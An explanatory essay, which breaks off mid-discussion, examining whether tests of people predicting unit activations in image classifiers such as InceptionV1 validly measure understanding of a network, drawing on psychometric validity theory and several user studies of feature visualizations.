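# Whether predicting unit activations is the right test of understanding a model

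## Units, activations and what a valid test must show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training then sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, often billions of them. So a developer can build a network that recognizes dogs without knowing how it does so, and the field of interpretability tries to find out how.

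Interpretability researchers commonly use the activation-prediction test to judge explanations of a network. They give a person or a language model an explanation of one small component of the network, then present new inputs and ask how strongly the component will respond. Whether good predictions show that the explanation helps people understand the network depends partly on how networks are structured and partly on what "understanding" means.

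### A unit that responds to dog faces

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers have studied its internals in unusual detail, notably in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020).

A unit is a component of a network that outputs a single number for each input. That number is the unit's activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation x from the layer below by a weight w, adds up the results along with a constant b, and replaces any negative total with zero:

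activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Activity in the earlier unit raises the activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in the picture, producing a number for each position. Engineers call this set of numbers a convolutional channel, and interpretability studies often average the numbers to get one activation per image.

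One unit in InceptionV1 has a high activation when the picture contains a dog's head, whichever way the dog is facing. Olah and colleagues had two main kinds of evidence for this, both of which people also see as explanations in activation-prediction tests. The first was natural exemplars, which are photographs from the dataset that activate the unit strongly. The second was a feature visualization, a synthetic image made by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the activation. It shows an anatomically impossible animal that is plainly a dog. Everything in the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, so the visualization is evidence about what causes the unit to activate. The exemplars are better evidence about how the unit behaves on real photographs, including whether an unrelated kind of picture also activates it.

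### Features, superposition and circuits

Some units respond to more than one kind of picture. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which don't seem to share any subtle property. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Because of units like this, they distinguish a unit from a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. A feature often corresponds to a direction across many units. To measure it, one multiplies each unit's activation by a weight specific to that feature and adds up the results. In the special case where a single unit represents the feature, every other unit's weight is zero.

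The car feature in InceptionV1 shows that a feature need not have its own unit. One of the later middle layers has a fairly pure car unit, which combines wheels at the bottom of its field with windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is instead spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units. They suggested that sharing frees units for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish them. This is geometrically possible because a layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles.

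(A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways to get one, for instance when the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual units.)

Suppose the dog-face unit is one of the units that carry a share of the car feature, so that the front of a car gives it a weak activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart, and many researchers have turned to it since 2023. It is a small additional network that rewrites the activations of a whole layer as a sum of learned directions:

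layer's activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a latent, and each f is the strength of that latent on the current input. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of many latents at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers use more latents than units in the hope that "dog face" and "car front" will each get their own latent. Like a unit, a latent has one number per input, so researchers can run activation-prediction tests on latents too.

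A circuit is a set of units or features, together with the weights between them, that carries out some computation. In InceptionV1, the dog-face unit is at the end of a circuit that has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and the dog-face unit takes input from both, so it responds to either orientation. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have managed with a much cruder unit that adds up eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The cruder unit would probably have much the same activations as the real one on ordinary photographs, but different activations on something like a scrambled face.

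### What makes a test valid

Long before anyone had a neural network to interpret, psychologists had to explain why a questionnaire score should count as a measurement of anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct, meaning one that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures.

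Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no further defence, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. To defend the anxiety reading, the tester has to work out what else should be true if it is correct, and check. Scores should be higher among people whose acquaintances rate them as tense, and higher among patients with an anxiety diagnosis than among people without one. Vocational aims, which would matter if the test measured ambition, should make almost no difference to scores. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network, and they required "a rigorous (though perhaps probabilistic) chain of inference" from test to construct.

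A test's validity therefore depends on what people take its scores to mean, as Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. The same activation-prediction test might be good evidence that a picture helps people guess which of two photographs excites a unit more, but poor evidence that they understand the classifier.

Messick described two main ways for an interpretation to fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the construct, as when a test of knowledge about the dog-face unit uses only photographs that excite it strongly and never a car. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when long-winded questions in a history exam penalize poor readers, or too easy, as when stray clues let people answer correctly without the relevant knowledge. If every image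 that strongly activates the unit has grass in the background, a participant can do well by matching green.

Three kinds of evidence help to rule such failures out:

- Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct that use different methods.
- Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement with measures of something else.
- Known-groups evidence is a difference in scores between groups that ought to differ on the construct.

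The first two come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, who required both. They argued that any score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so two tests can agree merely because they share a method. Their classic example of a failed test is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, which used memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at .31 to .48 with the part of an ordinary mental-alertness test that used the same sort of task. These correlations gave no evidence of a separate social intelligence. Activation-prediction scores might similarly reflect mostly a general skill at matching pictures, which a person could show with no network involved.

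Cronbach and Meehl illustrate validation by known groups with a scale of attitudes toward the church, which its makers checked by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale. A perfect split would also have been suspicious, since the two groups should overlap. A test of predicting activations could be checked the same way, by comparing people who have traced the left-and-right dog circuit with people who have seen nine photographs of dogs. If both groups score the same, the test is not detecting knowledge of the circuit.

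Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a test that closely resembles activation prediction. Many studies had measured "empathy" by having a judge briefly observe a person and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how the judge saw everybody, so a high score was not evidence of insight into anyone in particular. Similarly, someone who knows that late layers of image classifiers are full of animal detectors could guess "animal" for every unit and score well without understanding any particular unit.

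### From a score to a claim of understanding

With these tools it is possible to spell out the inference from activation prediction to understanding. It has five links, each claiming more than the one before:

1. People who see the explanation predict the unit's activation well on the test.
2. The explanation is informative about the inputs on the test.
3. People who have the explanation know how the unit responds over its whole range, from its strongest activations down to zero.
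4. They know what the unit does in the network.
5. They understand the model.

People may predict activations well even without the explanation, so the test needs a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. The survey applies this to predictions of a model's behaviour, but the same subtraction works for activations. If people get 95% right with the explanation and 90% right without it, the explanation adds five percentage points.

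An explanation can score well on the tested inputs without holding across the whole range. Imagine a dataset of 10,000 photographs in which the dog-face unit has an activation of 10 on 20 dogs, 0.5 on 400 cars and 0 on everything else. Anyone given the explanation "dog faces" would score perfectly on a test that pairs a dog with a random non-dog and asks which activates the unit more. But the dogs and the cars each contribute 200 to the unit's total activation, so the explanation misses half of that total. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that several common scoring methods, including those that use only highly activating inputs, fail basic sanity checks.

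Someone could know exactly when a unit is active without knowing what its activity does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats explanations of what activates a component separately from explanations of its downstream effects. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews experiments on artificial networks in which a strong response to a stimulus often did not mean that a unit mattered for processing it. Neuroscientists had long tended to assume that a cell responding strongly to a stimulus must matter in this way.

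The last step is to go from explaining one unit to explaining the model. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour would break down into statements about circuits. They may be right, but the effort could be enormous. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 connections. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the number of interventions (deliberate changes to a network's inputs or activations) needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

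A bad score is no easier to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two measures that should agree don't, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory that linked them. If people fail to predict the dog-face unit's activations, the explanation may be poor, the test may be badly designed, or the unit may not make sense to explain on its own.

### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

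The fifth link also depends on what understanding is, and neuroscience has an older dispute about that. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argued that prediction and understanding trade off in models of what neurons compute. Early models of the motor cortex gave each neuron a preferred direction of movement, weighted by its firing rate. Their assumptions were partly false, but a scientist could glance at the firing rates and say roughly where the arm would go. Later models used artificial neural networks and predicted movement better, but nobody could work out their predictions at a glance. Chirimuuta counts a model as intelligible if scientists can see its characteristic consequences without running the calculation. She expects the trade-off to last, since even a fully written-out equation for such a network would have too many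 nonlinear terms to grasp. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help people understand the brain. People may still learn a great deal from a hard model once someone has interpreted it.

Crook and Kästner seem right that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but neither side thinks accurate prediction is enough. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an example. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces involved, its outputs implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. A person who can tell by eye which photograph will excite the dog-face unit more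 does meet something like Chirimuuta's criterion for that one unit. If a language model makes the prediction, it's unclear that anyone meets it. But Crook and Kästner count rough prediction as only part of grasping a phenomenon. They think a person should also be able to answer a wide range of questions about it, and to intervene on it or at least describe how.

### Four tasks with the dog-face unit

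Sharkey and colleagues also define understanding practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals with it. Different goals require different knowledge. Suppose InceptionV1 labels a photograph of a silver car "pug".

To predict the dog-face unit's activation on this photograph, a person needs to know that the unit responds strongly to dog faces and weakly to the fronts of cars. They can make the prediction without knowing anything about the layers above it.

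Forecasting the label requires knowing more about the network. The network outputs whichever of a thousand categories scores highest, and a unit that responds to dog faces in general does little to distinguish a pug from a bulldog. The forecaster would have to know about many other units and how their effects add up. But forecasting behaviour can also be easy for reasons unrelated to understanding the network. If the photograph had shown an actual pug, anyone could have forecast "pug" by looking at it.

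Explaining the error means finding which internal activity caused it. Perhaps the car gave the dog-face unit an unusually high activation, which led later layers to produce the label "pug". One could test this by setting the unit to its normal value for correctly labelled cars and running the rest of the network again. If the label is still "pug", the unit's high activation didn't cause the mistake, even if someone had predicted that activation accurately.

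Someone choosing an edit has to know what else will change. Setting the unit to zero on every input might correct this photograph but spoil the labels of real dogs, and it would remove part of the car feature that later layers use for other cars. Weakening the weights that carry car information into the unit might do less damage, or more. Olah and colleagues regarded such predictions as a test of their claims, because a person who understands a circuit should be able to say what editing its weights will do. Successful editing alone is weaker evidence, because an engineer can try a hundred edits and keep the best one without knowing why it works. The measure in *Understanding AI from the Inside* partly addresses this problem by comparing how often people fix an error with and without an explanation, which accounts for the fixes they would have found anyway.

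## How people are tested on predicting unit activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit inside a network will do, about a decade after researchers began making these images. Their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studies convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family of image networks that includes InceptionV1. Earlier experiments with people had only looked at explanations of a network's final decisions. Several later studies reused or adapted the task Borowski and colleagues designed.

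### One trial of the two-choice task

Suppose a participant is working on the dog-face unit in InceptionV1. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, in this case photographs of dogs. The other side shows nine that activate it weakly, perhaps photographs of buildings and machinery. Two query images appear in the middle, say a spaniel and a bridge. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. They answer by clicking 1, 2 or 3 next to that image, which records both their choice and how confident they are. There is no time limit, and the screen shows the right answer afterwards. Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

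The query images are always photographs, but the reference images differ by condition. In one condition they are natural exemplars, and in another they are feature visualizations from a widely used method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017. A third condition has no reference images.

Borowski and colleagues measured each unit before the step that replaces negative totals with zero, so the "weakly activating" images are the ones that push the total furthest below zero. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and used only about 110 from each end, because they wanted to know how well people can do under the best possible conditions. More than 99% of the photographs lie in between and never appeared in a trial for that unit. To check that people were paying attention, they also included trials where one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants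 in the first experiment missed only 2 of 180 of these.

### Photographs against synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks worked through 45 units. They chose the right query image 92% of the time with natural exemplars (photographs) as references and 82% with feature visualizations. Without references, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with the photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline that the visualizations were expected to outperform.

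One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the query images were also photographs and people could match like with like. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as any photograph did, far outside the range the test covered. (Stopping the optimization early, at the level of the photographs, produced images with hardly any recognizable content.) Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, and that advocates of feature visualization had claimed it would capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. I think the reply is fair if the aim is to choose a tool for predicting activations on photographs, but it doesn't establish how much of the ten-point gap comes from knowing the unit better and how much from easier matching.

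The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many reference images people saw. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% and 72%. The extra images raised scores by 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. One plausible reason is that seeing nine varied photographs makes it easier to tell what they have in common.

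Ten of the 23 participants counted as experts because they knew about convolutional networks or had worked with them, and the other 13 were lay people. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = .44). Borowski and colleagues welcomed this because it meant future studies could recruit from the general public. But it also raises a question about the test's validity. The lay participants heard only that a "computer program" had some favourite images and that they should find another favourite. They could do this without knowing that networks have units, let alone what a particular unit does with its inputs.

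This isn't quite the known-groups comparison that Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires. The experts knew about networks in general, but there is no sign that they had studied these particular units, so they had no special knowledge for the test to detect. With groups of 13 and 10, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result shows that people don't need technical knowledge to score well.

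People may not need to work out what activates the unit. Some participants said they relied on the weakly activating references, and if one query image clearly belonged with those, they chose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this strategy works on two of the nine networks from a later study that used the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit, and kept the weakly activating ones. If people had needed the strongly activating references, they would have scored 50%, which is chance. They scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, both significantly above chance.

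So the true baseline for this version of the task is somewhat higher than 50%, and the condition without references doesn't reveal this. Elimination still comes nowhere near explaining scores above 90%. Knowing what a unit does *not* respond to is arguably a kind of knowledge about it, but a limited kind, because someone can learn that a unit is not a corn detector and have no idea what it does detect.

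In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 people saw only images that strongly activate a unit. From these they had to find another strongly activating image and the image that lowers the unit's total the most. They did well on the first task in every layer but had trouble with the second. This suggests that being able to recognize what activates a unit doesn't carry over to recognizing what inhibits it, and that people in the original task did well at both partly because they saw examples of both.

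### The occlusion task

Advocates of feature visualization made a more specific claim, that it separates what a unit responds to from what merely appears alongside it in photographs, because the optimization adds only what raises the activation. The two-choice task didn't test this. A dog's eyes usually appear with a dog's face, and often with a lawn or a lead, so a participant who thinks the dog-face unit responds to eyes will pick the same query image as one who thinks it responds to whole faces.

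Reviewers and audience members responded to the first paper by asking about causes, which led the same group to design a new task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They intervened by covering part of a photograph with a square.

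They made the query images for a unit in three steps:

1. Take a photograph that activates the unit very strongly.
2. Try a plain square, 40% as wide as the image, in every possible position, and record the unit's activation each time.
3. Keep two copies of the photograph, one with the square where it leaves the activation highest and one with the square where it leaves the activation lowest.

The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, along with two copies of another photograph, each with a square covering a different part. The participant has to say which copy activates the unit more. For the dog-face unit, one square might cover the dog's head and the other a patch of lawn. Because both copies come from the same photograph, noticing that it resembles the references no longer helps, and the participant has to know which part of it activates the unit.

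Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on 18 units from InceptionV1 under five conditions. Participants saw feature visualizations, natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch, or no references. The study tested 323 crowdworkers and analysed 50 per condition who passed checks on attention and effort. The two first authors also completed every trial as experts.

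Without references, people were right 60% of the time. With any kind of reference, they were right 66% to 68% of the time. (For feature visualizations, the paper's abstract gives 68% and its results section gives 67%, which the comparisons below use.) Each kind of reference helped significantly, but feature visualizations did not help significantly more than the others. The two experts, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness or confusion about the instructions can't explain much of the low scores.

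People can reach 60% without any information about the unit, probably because units in an image classifier tend to respond to the kinds of things that stand out in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that ignore the unit. One rule picks the copy in which the main object is less covered, and another picks the copy whose square hides the patch with less contrast. Both scored 63%, four points below the average participant with nine feature visualizations.

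The object rule depends on a person's judgement of what the main object is, and three of the researchers made these judgements separately. In the appendix, where a majority vote settled each trial, the rule scored 70%, which is more than the average participant scored with any kind of reference. But a majority vote removes some individual errors from the rule's score and not from the participants' scores, so 63% seems like the fairer number.

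On the occlusion task, people got 40% of trials wrong without help. Feature visualizations reduced this to 33%, removing about one error in six. In the original task, natural exemplars reduced errors from around 50% of trials to 8%.

To test whether this drop came from the change of task or from the move from a laboratory to an online platform, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task with 260 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with feature visualizations, so photographs kept their advantage online. The advantage disappeared only when people had to predict the effect of covering part of an image. This is good evidence that the two tasks measure different things, and that some of what people learn from nine photographs is what correlates with a high activation rather than what causes it.

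However, the low scores on the occlusion task are partly due to the task itself. For some photographs the two squares had nearly the same effect on the unit, and scores tended to be higher where the effects differed more. A square of fixed size may also fail to cover the relevant part of the image cleanly. Scores also varied a lot between units. One unit in a late layer, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, was fairly easy to predict with any kind of reference, while scores for most units were close to chance or just above it.

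### A newer visualization method

When a feature visualization doesn't help people, the cause could be either the unit or the method that made the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) provided evidence on this in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* by running the occlusion task with a new method, MACO.

MACO uses the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The 2017 method lets the optimization change both. In newer and deeper networks, this tends to fill the image with fine, repetitive texture that people can't interpret. MACO instead fixes every magnitude at its average value in real photographs and adjusts only the phases:

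image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases that the optimization adjusts to raise the activation, and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into a picture. Fixing the magnitudes should not make objects in the picture much harder to recognize, because people recognize objects mainly from the phases.

Fel and colleagues analysed data from 174 people, each of whom completed 57 trials on three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, a vision transformer. One group saw visualizations from the 2017 method. Two groups saw visualizations from MACO, one with a mask that hides unimportant areas and one without. A control group saw no visualizations.

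In a pilot study with 42 people, even the control group was right 83% of the time, because the harmless square often landed on the background and gave the answer away. The main study used different query images, in which this square covered another object or a different part of the same object. The pilot shows that raw scores on this task mean very little without a control group.

In the main study, both versions of MACO helped people significantly more than the 2017 method did. Compared with the control group, which saw no visualizations, MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 75% or 79% of the time. Results with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from the control group's.

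The units were the same for every group and only the images differed, so the 2017 method's weak results on these units were due at least partly to the method. A researcher who had tried only that method would have been wrong to attribute the results to the units.

It's less clear what this implies for units inside a network. Fel and colleagues took all of their units from the output layer, where each one stands for a category such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". Training had fixed what these units should respond to, so they were known to have a describable meaning. A participant who recognized broccoli in the visualization could choose the query image with more visible broccoli. Most units in earlier layers aren't guaranteed to have a describable meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents this experiment, suggests repeating it with meaningful directions across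 many units.

Fel and colleagues also had no condition with natural exemplars, so their study can't say whether MACO catches up with ordinary photographs.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO still produces repetitive patterns on modern networks, and they stopped maximizing the activation. Their method adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for real photographs, with more weight on the activations that matter to the chosen unit. The weighting is meant to leave out things like the grass behind a bird when the unit responds only to the beak. In their own user study, people found the results more understandable than those of earlier methods. VITAL's images are also more like natural exemplars, which fits with what Borowski and colleagues found about photographs.

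### What the null results say

People sometimes cite these studies as evidence that feature visualization doesn't work, or even that single units don't make sense. The actual findings are much narrower:

- On pairs of very different photographs, feature visualizations helped people, but less than natural exemplars did. (This is a significant difference in favour of photographs, so it isn't a null result at all.)
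- On occluded photographs, feature visualizations helped people about as much as natural exemplars, mixtures and blurred photographs did.
- On occluded photographs and units in the output layer, Fel and colleagues did not find a significant benefit from the 2017 method over no visualizations.

The last two results are null, but neither shows that the true difference is zero. The margins of error in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues were plus or minus three to five points, so it could have missed a difference of a few points between kinds of reference.

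The second and third findings differ on whether the 2017 method beat having no references, but the size of the effect was similar in both studies. Fel and colleagues report how far MACO exceeded the control group and how far it exceeded the 2017 method. Subtracting one from the other shows that people with the 2017 method had about 30% higher odds of a right answer than the control group. In the earlier study, the rise from 60% to 67% means about 35% higher odds. The networks and units were different, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the two studies seem to have measured the same small benefit.

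The results don't show that units can't be understood, because each study compared only a few kinds of image. People might do better with a written description, a diagram of the unit's inputs, or better images. The first study has direct evidence that a failure can be specific to one kind of reference. For the unit that was hardest with feature visualizations, only four of the ten participants chose correctly, but nine of ten did with photographs. For another unit, four of ten chose correctly with photographs and nine of ten with visualizations. Ten answers per unit is too few to put much weight on the exact numbers, but anyone who had used only one kind of reference would probably have called one of these units uninterpretable.

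### The case for the task

The best argument for testing people this way is that researchers otherwise mostly looked at the images and judged whether they seemed convincing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate. They repeat Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random static. The optimal image for such a unit may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. In a two-choice trial where static is the right answer, the square wouldn't help people choose, and their scores would show this.

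Leavitt and Morcos recommended that researchers state falsifiable hypotheses, measure the outcome, compare it with a baseline, and run controlled experiments with people when a method is meant to inform people. Activation-prediction tests do all of this. The network determines the right answer, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. This matters because when Borowski and colleagues asked participants in the first study how intuitive the visualizations were, the ratings varied widely and averaged out to neutral, even though the participants' choices showed that the images helped.

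The tests have also disproved a popular claim, at least for the 2017 method. Many researchers believed that feature visualizations give people more precise information about a unit than photographs do, especially about what causes it to activate. Two experiments tested this belief, and neither confirmed it. I find this the most impressive thing about the paradigm, because the researchers who ran the first experiment had expected the opposite.

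The task is also fairly close to what researchers do with units. They look at visualizations and natural exemplars, often side by side, form an idea of what the unit responds to, and apply that idea to new images. Olah and colleagues began this way with the dog-face unit. Other groups can also add new methods to the comparison, as Fel and colleagues did with MACO.

But Leavitt and Morcos considered falsifiability only a minimum requirement. They warned that visualizations can also lead people to assume that a unit is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, or that its behaviour is representative of the whole network's. These assumptions correspond to the last two links between a test score and understanding the model, and activation-prediction tests don't check them. Leavitt and Morcos regarded a hypothesis as stronger if it was about how the network functions, for example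 that removing a certain feature will reduce accuracy on images containing it by a predictable amount. The occlusion task is a little closer to testing such a hypothesis because it involves an intervention, but the intervention is on the input and the outcome is still a single unit's activation.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a falsifiable claim about the source of a model's error needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success. They think many current explanations of language models don't meet these requirements. A good activation-prediction score would not meet any of them by itself, though a unit whose activations nobody can predict would be a poor basis for such a claim.

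Borowski and colleagues called their task a form of forward simulation, in which a person uses an input and an explanation to predict what the model will compute. They said this is only one specific way to measure how informative an explanation is, and that it doesn't show whether the explanation would help with other purposes, such as comparing networks. They also noted that they had designed the task to make scores as high as possible, so people might do worse on query images with less extreme activations. Later researchers made the choice between query images harder. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), for example, the two query images are about equally similar to the image that the explanation is about.

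## How the choice of test inputs and scoring rule changes the result

The original two-choice task takes its query images from the two ends of a unit's activation range. This makes an explanation look better than it is, because someone with only a vague idea of what the dog-face unit responds to can still choose correctly between a spaniel and a bridge. To distinguish a vague idea from a precise one, the test would need photographs of things like a cat, a teddy bear or a dog seen from behind, which are less likely to come from either end of the range.

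### Nine networks at the extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on a much larger scale to test whether bigger networks have units that are easier to predict. They had two reasons to expect this. Networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on things people would also notice. Larger networks also have more units, so they might have less need for superposition.

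The nine networks in the study ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of these passed all the quality checks.

With natural exemplars as references, people were right about 80% of the time on every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old at the time. The networks' own accuracy at classifying photographs varied far more, from around 60% to 85%. Feature visualizations helped less than natural exemplars on all seven networks the study tested them on, so the result of Borowski and colleagues wasn't specific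 to InceptionV1.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain from scale, and could have missed only a fairly small one. They decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of that size. But all nine networks are small by today's standards, so the study provides little evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

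### Less extreme photographs

The 80% figure comes from photographs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. For each unit, the researchers ranked the roughly 1.28 million training images by activation, took the top 180 as candidates for reference images, and used the next 20 as query images. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking.

They then made the task harder on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger dataset. The reference images still came from the very ends of the ranking, but the query images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, with matching percentiles at the low end. Even the mildest change, to the 99th percentile, moved the query images from about the 200th most activating photograph to about the 12,800th.

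Scores with natural exemplars dropped steeply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. Scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test visualizations at the lower percentiles. Some units that people had predicted easily at the extremes became hard to predict, while the scores of others fell much less.

Part of this drop would happen even to someone with a fairly good idea of the unit, because the two query images are now closer together. If activations followed a bell curve, the gap between them would shrink from about 7 standard deviations in the easy task to 4.7, 3.3 and finally 2.1. A slightly wrong idea of the unit can easily reverse the answer when the gap is 2, but is unlikely to when it is 7. The 80% figure is still not a good measure of how well people know a unit, because most photographs are in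 the middle, and even the hardest version of the task leaves out the 70% between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the change was fair. If a unit's highest activations formed a small separate cluster, caused by one kind of picture, while something else caused its moderate activations, the reference images would give no information about the query images, and nobody could be expected to do well. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the high end. They concluded that the harder query images probably showed the same kind of unit behaviour as the easy ones.

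This check is weaker than it looks. The 15 units came from InceptionV1, while the harder tasks used the other two networks. More importantly, two kinds of picture can activate a unit at overlapping strengths, so that their combined activations form a single smooth hump. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit in ResNet-50 whose highest activations come from snow and skiing, and whose lower activations come from dog-like animals. Someone shown nine photographs of ski slopes would not learn that the unit also responds to dog-like animals.

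If many units are like this, the low scores are partly due to the references, and people might do better with references from the whole range. Either way, nine extreme photographs are a poor explanation of what a unit does on ordinary ones.

### What a maximum leaves open

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust extremes. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that feature visualization tries to find the input that maximizes a function, and that someone can know where a function has its maximum and still know very little about its other values.

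Suppose a unit's activation depends on a single quantity x between 0 and 1. Its lowest activation is 0, at x = 0, and its highest is 10, at x = 1. Here are two units that fit this description:

- Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then climbs steadily to 10.
- Unit B climbs steadily to 10 by x = 0.5, then stays there.

An explanation that shows only the two extremes is the same for both units. But at x = 0.5, unit A's activation is 0 and unit B's is 10, so any prediction a person makes from the explanation will be wrong by at least 5 for one of the units. Someone who saw no images and knew only the range could always answer 5 and never be wrong by more than 5.

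Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any neural network unit and any method of predicting activations from its extremes, there is a possible unit with the same extremes whose activation on some input differs from the prediction by at least half the range. The extremes don't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the function only ever rises or only ever falls, as both units above do. Exact prediction is possible if the function is known to be a straight line in one variable, and knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change sometimes helps. The argument also applies to natural exemplars, because two functions can share their top ten images and still differ a lot on other images.

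They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations no longer reflect how it responds to photographs.

They checked whether visualizations and photographs take similar paths through the layers of an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They used its output units, whose categories are known. If a visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this with rank correlations between the activations in each layer, and scaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs from one category and 0 as similar as photographs from different categories.

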